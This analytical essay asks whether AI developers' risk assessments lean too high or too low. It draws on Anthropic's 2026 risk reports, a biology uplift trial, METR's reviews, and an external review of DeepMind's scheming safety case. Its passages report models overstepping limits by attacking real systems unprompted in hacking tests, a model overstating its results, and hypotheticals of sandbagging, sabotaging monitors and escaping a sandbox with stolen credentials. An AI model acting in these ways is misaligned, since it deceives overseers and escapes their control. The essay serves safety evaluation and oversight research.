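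In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would sabotage its work or someone else's as "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent incidents in which models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" but that it had raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic argued on both sides of this decision.

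The August report also disclosed that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic left vetting to the vendors that hired the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the logs, so nobody at the company saw which exchanges the classifiers would have flagged.

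Anthropic later had another of its models search the stored conversations. It marked 1,197 as high risk, and 757 of those came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the danger in practice, partly because most of the conversations were short.

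Whether these changes show that earlier ratings understated the risk depends on the rating, but for biological weapons they do. The gap was already nine months old when Anthropic published the February report, which the company now admits "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised that report's rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The assessors could miss the gap without misreading any test, because they had not thought to examine those platforms.

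On misalignment, the models had changed too. The February report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, while the August report covered Mythos 5 and a still more capable model for internal use. The earliest of the known incidents happened in April, after the first report came out, so "very low" may have been a fair rating for February's models. But that rating rested partly on the assumption that Anthropic would notice this kind of behaviour, and Anthropic did not notice the April incident for about three months. It began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, notes that Anthropic's automated monitor read only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which all the incidents occurred.

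Oversights like the one with the contractors' platforms usually make a risk look smaller than it is. A company knows which safeguards it has built and is unlikely to leave one out of its report, so anything it overlooks is more likely to be a weakness. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion, writing that the discovery made it think other unknown problems of this kind were more likely. Its upward revisions are weaker evidence that its findings tend to be too low, because there are only two reports and even an unbiased assessor would often revise upward while models were getting stronger.

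### The charge that developers exaggerate

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger on purpose. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was responding to an essay about the dangers of AI by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought would hurt start-ups.

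In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations with little human help. Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He accused the companies of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

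Both accusations have some logic. A company with billions in revenue can afford lawyers and safety teams that a start-up can't. News that a model is too dangerous to release is also free publicity for its abilities.

Amodei replied to Sacks a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense. He also said the company had supported an exemption in California's SB 53 for businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups but a weaker one to LeCun. A developer that gives its model away can't add filters to other people's copies or take them back, so a strict rule about safeguards would burden open models more than closed ones, however small the company.

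Anthropic said it published the hacking case to help other organisations defend themselves. It also reported that Claude had often overstated its results to the hackers and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. That detail made the case somewhat less alarming, so a company that only wanted to frighten people would have had reason to leave it out.

The critics also had interests of their own. Sacks belonged to an administration that opposed state regulation of AI, and LeCun's employer gave models away. We can't tell from their motives whether they were right, just as we can't with Anthropic or with the tobacco industry's complaint about the EPA's confidence interval. If developers inflate danger, their alarming claims should tend to fail when somebody checks them.

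### Do AI firms behave like tobacco firms?

Other critics make nearly the opposite charge, that technology companies manage research as cigarette companies did. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla made the most detailed comparison in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which predates the current generation of AI models. They argued that large technology firms, like tobacco firms, pay academics to look socially responsible, to influence universities and the questions researchers ask, and to find sympathetic experts they can promote.

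Amodei has used the same history to explain why Anthropic publicises its models' failures. In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, he warned that AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and didn't talk about them. Unlike the tobacco industry, which denied for decades that its product killed people, the heads of several AI companies have said in public that theirs might.

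General warnings cost AI developers little money, though. Amodei can say that AI might be catastrophic without losing a sale, but finding that this month's model is too dangerous to release would cost his company money. The tobacco comparison is therefore more useful for specific findings. Judge Kessler checked the cigarette companies' public claims against their private files, but outsiders can't do the same with an AI developer's findings.

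Anthropic has come closest to allowing the comparison. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its internal documents, code and staff messages, and asked whether a draft of the August report misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. In a 24-minute review, the model noted its conflict of interest and called the draft largely faithful, but wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had cut an informative incident. A Claude model is a poor judge of Claude models, and Anthropic published the report without expanding on the points it conceded. But it also published the criticisms, and it is hard to imagine Brown & Williamson publishing its memo about doubt.

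### Testing the charge of exaggeration on biology

AI models' high scores on written biology tests led many people to fear that AI would let amateurs make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 used the internet without AI.

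The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that used harmless materials to imitate virus production. They received safety training but no other laboratory instruction. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it got that far. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful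 than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people using AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

The result surprised specialists and forecasters with strong track records, who had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would finish the core tasks. According to METR, several people then lowered their estimates of the current risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions.

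Written tests had therefore encouraged too much alarm about what a novice could do in a laboratory in mid-2025. But the trial can't show that AI gave no help. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a weakness it shared with the small studies of passive smoking. The experts had predicted that AI would make completion 2.25 times as likely, which falls within the trial's range of 0.24 to 2.62 for the core tasks. They were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but they may have been right about how much AI would help.

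The trial had other limits. The participants had four hours of AI training, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They did not test people with scientific training, whom AI might help more. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. It was consulted about parts of the design but had no authority over the design. Advance registration makes it less likely that the Forum's involvement affected the result.

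The models' mistakes partly explain the weak result, and newer models may not repeat them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, people had to choose materials and a method before doing any lab work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 77 people with AI as choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so poor manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. The 29 may have been the more able participants, in which case 41% overstates how well the others would have done with a workable combination. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect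 future trials to show that AI helps more, though nobody has yet published one that does.

Other researchers have long doubted that the laboratory barrier offers much protection. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users toward a weapon. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so relying on people's inexperience is a poor strategy. These arguments concern what a determined person could do with a model's advice, whereas Hong and colleagues measured how often an ordinary novice succeeded. Both questions matter because an attack needs only one success.

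One of the models that participants used was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with extra safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had claimed only to be uncertain, and a trial that couldn't exclude a doubling doesn't contradict that, though critics could call the safeguards a false alarm. The failed predictions came from people who treated a score on a written test as a forecast of what would happen in a laboratory.

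Some developers still depend on written exercises. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the developer Reflection described a small trial in which novices without laboratory access wrote plans using either its model Beam or Kimi K3, another company's model. Reflection acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody had checked whether the plans would work. The exercise may exaggerate what a novice could really do. But Reflection used it to judge how much danger Beam *adds* to what is already available, and that comparison can make the risk finding too low. If each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, danger can grow in small steps without any company finding a serious risk.

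### How the lean differs by domain

In biology, people relying on written tests overestimated how much the models of mid-2025 would help novices. Nobody has comparable laboratory evidence for the models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether current findings are too high or too low. The review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI helps much more with computer work than with physical work. If so, written tests would still overstate how much the models help. Findings about safeguards have instead understated the risk, since Anthropic called it very low while overlooking 133 million unprotected exchanges. A challenge team would do better to attack the safeguards than to argue that the models know a lot of biology.

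In cybersecurity, findings are more likely to be too low. Hacking tests are much more realistic than written biology tests, because a model that breaks into a computer in a test could break into a similar one outside it. Several companies' models have demonstrated this ability on real victims, so it is hard to exaggerate. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times, with the usual safeguards off and the internet available. In ten of the runs, models acted against real targets without being told to. Anthropic's risk reports have no chapter on cyberattacks and give them no rating, even though cyber incidents were the main reason the misalignment rating rose.

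Developers may also be testing for too narrow a danger. In its September 2026 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic wrote that many commentators focus on AI finding and exploiting new flaws. In its view, the larger risk is that attackers can now carry out every stage of an attack faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. A test like ExploitBench measures only part of that. Anthropic has some interest in looking vigilant, but it was describing harm done with its own product.

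It is hardest to judge whether risk findings are too low or too high in automated research, because the evidence is soft and a company has strong motives to err either way. For example, an unreleased Anthropic model was a big step by one measure and a small one by another. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the company's general index of ability, it led by only about 1.5 points, or roughly a month of normal progress, as thezvi calculated.

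A company has a reason to deny that its models can do researchers' work, because admitting it triggers stricter rules. But investors may welcome such an admission. Anthropic's two statements about the research threshold in November 2026 fit both motives, since it expressed doubt in a safety document and confidence in a financial filing. A reviewer who read only one of them would misjudge which way Anthropic leans.

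## What do reviewers find when they set out to show that an AI system is unsafe?

Safety engineers argue for one-sided challenge on grounds that, unlike Moynihan's, don't depend on anyone's track record. They think people who write a safety case lean toward concluding that the system is safe because their job is to argue that it is, so reviewers should lean toward concluding that it's unsafe.

### Why engineers want someone to argue for danger

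Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She argues that they encourage confirmation bias, because people who start by presuming that a system is safe enough will usually find evidence that supports the presumption and overlook evidence that doesn't. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), her objections echo the ones Haddon-Cave raised after the Nimrod crash. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she also complained that safety work starts too late and concentrates on compliance. To counter the bias, she proposes that reviewers set out to show that the system is unsafe.

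Other engineers dispute parts of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) rejected the charge that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accepted that confirmation bias was a credible worry. Ladkin (2014), in a mailing-list discussion headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, if the bias was such a serious problem, the engineers who approve aircraft designs for the American regulator didn't suffer from it "in spades". That was a fair question at the time, because many of those engineers work for the manufacturers. It is weaker now. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and a congressional inquiry then criticised the regulator for leaving too much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. Commercial pressure could explain that failure just as well as confirmation bias.

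Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the argument to AI. They expect developers who write safety cases to reason towards a particular answer rather than an accurate one. A developer might, for example, test a model's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to bring it out. They want opponents with the opposite biases, rather than impartial developers, so that the two sets of biases "cancel each other out", much as those of defence lawyers and prosecutors do in court.

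The main practical evidence offered for biasing reviewers toward danger is an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system could launch a missile by accident. Someone involved in the review credited the reviewers' different mindset, specifically their lack of a strong bias toward confirming that the system was safe. That supports independent review, but it doesn't show that a bias toward danger works better than no bias at all. The analogy to a court assumes that opposing biases cancel, but they do so only if they are about the same size and somebody weighs the two sides. The procedure Barrett and colleagues propose has no judge, because the developer revises its own safety case after each round of criticism.

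### Defeaters and counter-cases in a small example

Barrett and colleagues work through part of a safety case about cyberattacks. A developer can't test whether its model would help with kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so it promises to react quickly. If the model helps someone invent a new attack, the developer will take the model offline within seven days. That promise depends on three claims:

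- monitoring will detect any new kind of attack within one day;
- staff will update the safety case within five days of that;
- the company will then take the model offline within one day.

One defeater is that attackers have often kept new methods hidden for weeks, which undermines the claim about monitoring. Another is that executives under commercial pressure might keep a profitable system running despite the emergency plan. A successful drill wouldn't remove that doubt, because nobody loses money in a drill.

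A reviewer could argue from these doubts that the developer will learn of attacks late, because victims often don't report them, and that its managers will have reasons to delay even then. The reviewer could conclude that the seven-day promise offers little protection and that the developer shouldn't rely on it to justify releasing the model.

Even if all of this is right, it doesn't show that the model would help attackers, and if it wouldn't, a slow reaction harms nobody.

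Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0. Under this method, some defeaters make a claim false if they hold up, while others only make it "unsupported". But an unsupported claim also leaves every claim that rests on it unsupported, so one open doubt about monitoring can leave the whole safety case without support. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), John Rushby, one of the method's designers, holds that an argument should be "indefeasible", meaning that its makers have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their assessment. Reviewers using this method can fail a safety case over a small doubt as well as a large one.

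### What DeepMind argued

Google DeepMind published its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. In the first of the case's two parts, DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it, to make use of them. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI model under similar oversight would have to be as good at hiding as those employees.

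The second part was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. DeepMind gave the model five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness, and it did poorly enough for the company to conclude this. If both parts hold, the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it tried. The developer then does not have to prove that the model has good intentions, which is much harder.

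Six outside reviewers spent three months on this argument. They followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. They came from SaferAI, City St George's, University of London, and a taskforce at the non-profit Arcadia Impact. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one person's ideas.

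According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the team also wanted to find out how useful outside review is, and concluded that it is useful. The lead editor, Stephen Barrett, had already recommended this kind of challenge in the 2025 paper. A long list of faults therefore suited the team, but readers can check most of them against what DeepMind wrote.

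### What the reviewers found

The reviewers' simplest finding was that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers couldn't assess a claim with no threshold, so they chose their own: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands. DeepMind had not defined "internal deployment" either. This could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs software on billions of devices.

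The reviewers then used two software failures to challenge the first part of the argument. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Since nobody was hiding anything in either case, the reviewers concluded that a single change that passes ordinary checks can cause severe harm, so a harmful model might not need exceptional stealth.

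The reviewers graded how strongly the test results supported each claim. They found "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They gave the same grades for situational awareness. In nine of the 11 situational awareness tests, the solution was for the model to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a settings file. All of them also tested a model working largely by itself. In practice a company might connect the model to memory, internal documents and other software, which could supply the knowledge it lacked in the test.

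The reviewers combined these doubts into three counter-cases. The first was that the tests couldn't rule out the two abilities, partly because a capable model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly. The second was that DeepMind had assumed strong human oversight without describing it. An AI model can produce more work than people can check, and its copies may all make the same mistake. If it also writes the software that monitors it, it could sabotage the monitoring. The third was that testing a product is never enough alone in industries such as aviation, where regulators also examine how the company works. A developer might update the model after testing it, or relax its controls to save money.

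The team listed 20 defeaters, but DeepMind's researchers had already noted ten of them, which counts against the argument from confirmation bias. They had written, for instance, that people might oversee AI models less closely than they oversee employees, and that a model might act too fast for anyone to stop it. They called these doubts important but concluded that their argument would hold for the near future. The reviewers could fairly object that DeepMind hadn't said how large the remaining risk was or why it was acceptable.

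The reviewers also looked for routes to harm that DeepMind's argument didn't cover. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests an AI agent in a carelessly set up environment that gives it a powerful account and open internet access. The agent steals passwords and gains a foothold outside the company. The reviewers judged this moderately plausible. They said the agent would need hacking skill and planning, and that stealth and situational awareness would help but weren't necessary. In July 2026, about three months after the date on their paper (April 27), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. The harm disclosed from that incident is well below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, but the incident also began in a test environment.

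Finally, they asked how long the safety case would stay valid. DeepMind had limited it to the model's immediate successors over about four months. The reviewers pointed out that developers are trying to make models better at planning and at understanding people, which would also make them better at scheming. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, DeepMind later reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved on its misalignment tests but was still too inconsistent to raise an alarm. Each such improvement weakens the argument that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

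### Did the review drift toward the worst case?

Research on scheming tends to cause alarm. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares it with 1970s experiments that tried to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. According to the paper, claims about scheming need to be defensible because the findings could influence policy and the media have reported them "often in lurid terms". The review of DeepMind's safety case is open to similar suspicions.

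The reviewers never estimated the probability of harm. They said that any figures would be highly subjective, and that the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. But they rated some routes to disaster as "medium" or "low-to-moderate" in plausibility, and described possible consequences that included attacks on power and water supplies and help with biological weapons. A reader could easily conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers did write that their counter-cases "do not attempt to show that severe harm will occur", unlike Team B, which turned its doubts into forecasts. However, that sentence appears only in an appendix.

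The reviewers treated uncertainty as a reason for caution when they decided how strict to be. They classified the safety case as "high criticality", which calls for the most rigorous standards, because harm could be severe, many people could be exposed, and it was unclear whether anyone could control the model. DeepMind had been vague about exposure and control, and the reviewers took the more cautious view of both. That is reasonable if the developer carries the burden of proof. But "high criticality" means that a mistake would be very harmful, and a reader who takes it to mean that a mistake is likely counts the same caution twice.

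The first counter-case also departs somewhat from the team's own assessment of the evidence. Two members of the team had judged that two of DeepMind's five stealth tests did little to support its claim, because the results had several possible explanations. In the counter-case, those two tests became "weak evidence against it". One possible reason is that models in one of the tests swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected, but the team had also described that test as a poor measure of stealth.

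The counter-case also treats sandbagging too severely. Suppose a model without the ability always fails a test, while a model with it deliberately fails one time in five and otherwise passes. Failure is then five times as common among models without the ability, so it is still useful evidence that a model lacks it. DeepMind would need to argue that sandbagging is rare, but not prove that it never happens. The reviewers wrote that systems capable of severe harm usually have to show a failure rate of around one in a billion, which testing alone can't establish. They are probably right, but the same objection applies to every AI model, so it doesn't help establish whether this one is more dangerous than another.

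A defender of Google DeepMind could also object that the reviewers held a research paper to the standards of a release decision. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, the company called its approach to misalignment exploratory, said its capability levels for this risk were "intended for illustration only", and set no rules for how much of the risk to accept. It still called the approach exploratory two months later, in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

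The reviewers said that they couldn't tell what DeepMind had used the safety case for, that they were applying the stricter standard, and that the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field. Applying the stricter standard was defensible, because DeepMind cited the safety case in the document it published about Gemini 2.5 Pro's abilities and limits, and it released the model. If the safety case played no part in that decision, outsiders would want to know what did. DeepMind has since treated these abilities more formally, listing a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness in the *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates that version to April 17, ten days before the review, so the published review can't have prompted the change.

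The accidents at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital are harder to defend as counterexamples, because they were honest mistakes and DeepMind was writing about a model that covertly works against its developers. The reviewers replied that DeepMind's main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was broader and did not mention scheming. They understood that DeepMind had worded it broadly on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm of any kind. The CrowdStrike accident does refute one of the supporting claims, that people under ordinary oversight "cannot cause severe harm".

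But one counter-example refutes only a claim that something cannot happen. DeepMind's summary of its paper made a weaker claim, that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. To challenge that claim, the reviewers would have to show how often bad changes get through, and companies install a huge number of updates for every one that causes a failure like CrowdStrike's. Knight Capital's loss also doesn't count as severe harm by the reviewers' own definition, because it was well below their $1 billion threshold.

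The reviewers had a better example but mentioned it only in a list in an appendix. The French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, hid enormous bets from it with fictitious trades. Kerviel was an insider who deliberately deceived the people overseeing him, as a scheming model would, and the loss was far above the threshold. DeepMind could still reply that he was unusually good at deceiving them, since he had worked in the department that processed trades and knew its controls. But the two sides would then at least be arguing about the claim DeepMind cared most about.

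DeepMind does not appear to have responded publicly to the review. Rohin Shah, its head of AGI alignment and safety, gave his own views on some of the same issues in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, an interview that isn't about the review. He recommends outside auditors with reasonable access to the company, because good judgements about safety depend on a lot of detail. He also thinks AI progresses smoothly enough for a developer to rely on recent tests of an earlier model, if it sets its warning threshold well below the dangerous level. That would partly answer the reviewers' worry about how long a safety case lasts. But he says that whether a model has bad intentions can change sharply between versions, so developers should check for them before every release.

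### What would keep a danger-only review from drifting

The reviewers found real faults, though they worked part-time for a few months and had no access to the model. A decision-maker who read the review would know what to ask DeepMind next, but not whether the risk from Gemini 2.5 Pro was one in ten or one in a million. This is partly because of the format. Reviewers list everything that could weaken an argument, and a list of 20 doubts looks more alarming than a list of three, even if none of the 20 would change the decision.

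Ranking the doubts, or defeaters, by how much they change the estimate would help most. Barrett and colleagues show how a developer might do this with their seven-day promise. Using invented figures, they start with 17% confidence that the developer would keep it. Disproving the doubt about monitoring would raise that to 25%, while disproving the doubt about executives would raise it only to 20%, so the monitoring doubt deserves attention first. They then score each doubt by adding its effect to the probability that it is correct, and dividing by the effort needed to settle it. Multiplying the effect by the probability would be better, because adding them can rank a doubt that is certainly correct but makes no difference above one that matters.

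Reviewers can't rely too heavily on such figures. In the same example, the developer would need more than 99% confidence in each of seven elements to reach 95% overall. Spelling out more steps therefore lowers a developer's total, and a hostile reviewer could lower it just by splitting one step into three. Barrett and colleagues also asked 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, cast as experts in different fields, how likely various doubts were to be correct. Seven of the eight answers fell between 62% and 73%, too close together to help much in ranking the doubts. Rough categories would be more honest. A reviewer could say whether a defeater would leave the estimate of danger about the same, double it, or raise it tenfold, and give reasons.

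Reviewers should also say whether each defeater shows that a claim is false or only that the evidence for it is weak. The CrowdStrike example showed that one of DeepMind's claims was false, while the repetitiveness of the situational awareness tests only weakened the evidence for another. Reviewers should check that their counter-examples fit the definitions they have chosen, a check that would have excluded Knight Capital. They should attack the most careful version of the developer's claim as well as the broadest, because a developer can answer an attack on careless wording by rewording the claim.

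It would also help if reviewers published the attacks that failed. The DeepMind reviewers brainstormed several counter-cases and developed the three most promising, but they didn't say what happened to the rest. If a team tries 30 attacks and 27 fail, the failures are evidence that the safety case is fairly sound, and readers who see only the other three will think it is worse than it is.

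## What do reviewers find when they are free to agree with the developer?

The reviewers who attacked DeepMind's safety case never had to say how dangerous Gemini 2.5 Pro was. Reviewers who are free to agree with a developer have to take a position, and METR has done so on several of Anthropic's risk findings since October 2025. It gives one verdict on whether Anthropic's conclusion is right and another on whether Anthropic's argument supports it. The verdicts can differ, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is bad.

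| Date | What METR reviewed | What METR could see | Verdict on the conclusion | Verdict on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts with and without redactions, other material | Agreed that the risk was very low | One disagreement, which slightly lowered METR's confidence |
| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, other non-public evidence | Agreed that the risk was very low | Evidence mostly clear, but the reasoning needed strengthening |
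| May 2026 | Automated-research section of the February risk report | Some non-public material | Agreed that the risk was very low, on other evidence | The report did not support its conclusion |
| November 2026 | Automated-research section of the August risk report | Private version of the report, internal data, interviews | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought an early warning threshold might have been crossed | The public version understated how fast progress had become |

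METR published another, shorter review in October 2026, of the August report's section on misaligned models.

### Agreeing about sabotage

The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic wrote the pilot report to practice for obligations it might later face under its own policy. The company argued that there was very little risk that its models would, on their own initiative, take harmful actions that contributed to a catastrophe. METR saw drafts with and without redactions, so it could check whether the redacted passages mattered to the argument.

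When METR (2026) reviewed the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, it also had evidence of its own. It had run some unpublished tests and measured the model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete about half the time. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test and might have misbehaved in ways nobody had detected.

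METR accepted the rating in March but was right to press its worry about detection. The following month an Anthropic model attacked a real system during a security test, and the company took about three months to notice.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's finding on automated research. Anthropic had argued in its February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 doing research by itself in any field. METR found that the staff survey behind this claim provided little evidence about the risk.

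One problem was the survey's small size. If 15 people answered a question, all of them said no, and they were a random sample of the staff, as many as 18% of all employees could still have said yes, by the usual 95% standard. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. This hardly changed what the survey could show, since the upper limit with 16 negative answers would be 17%, but it was a careless mistake in a document about catastrophic risk, and it made the result look a little more reassuring.

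METR also objected to how Anthropic framed the questions and how few possible answers it offered. Its own research gave it reason to be careful about this. In a survey that METR (2026) published the same month, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median reported change in the *value* of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

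If Anthropic's employees overrate how much AI helps them, as the programmers did, its survey probably overstated what the model could do, and therefore the danger. METR objected that the answers were unreliable, whichever way they erred. A team told to argue for more danger would have had little reason to mention the experiment.

METR's last criticism went beyond the survey to Anthropic's choice to ask whether a model could replace researchers entirely. A model that falls well short of that could still greatly speed up research. If people and AI together made three years of progress in one, society would have a third of the time to prepare for the results, even though no model could do the work alone.

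METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't carry out research independently in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. The lack of reports is some evidence, since many outsiders were using the model, but it is weaker than the tests because a company that had automated part of its research might well keep quiet about it.

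Neither piece of evidence was available to Anthropic when it released the model. The decision turned out well, but the company's argument didn't justify it. A reviewer who judged only the conclusion would have missed that, and one who reported only the argument's faults could have left readers thinking that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

METR also reviewed the corrections Anthropic planned to make, but told readers to rely on its original review, which covers the argument as Anthropic first made it. If reviewers publish only their opinion of a corrected text, outsiders can't tell how much the developer got wrong on its own.

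METR had also recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning of faster progress. The August report included such evidence, which led to a different kind of disagreement.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold by July?

Anthropic's current threshold for automated research is an early warning that a developer should reach before the danger becomes severe. The dispute over July concerned a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI, not a model that could replace the whole research staff. According to Zinner, a doubling means making what would have been two years of improvement in one year. Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress it made before AI contributed much, and with what it would expect now without AI's help. It can decide that it has crossed the threshold if it either observes or expects a doubling.

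In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which also read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures.

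"Less than a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but it is also true of 1.1, and a reader who knew the threshold was 2 would have assumed Anthropic had some margin. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR rated the risk from the July models as low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they hadn't. These positions are compatible because the estimate of 1.97 is quite uncertain, which leaves a real chance that the true figure is above 2, and because crossing an early-warning threshold doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe likely.

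### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR based that review on a much larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took more than eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

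METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and said it would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 times or three times the old one.

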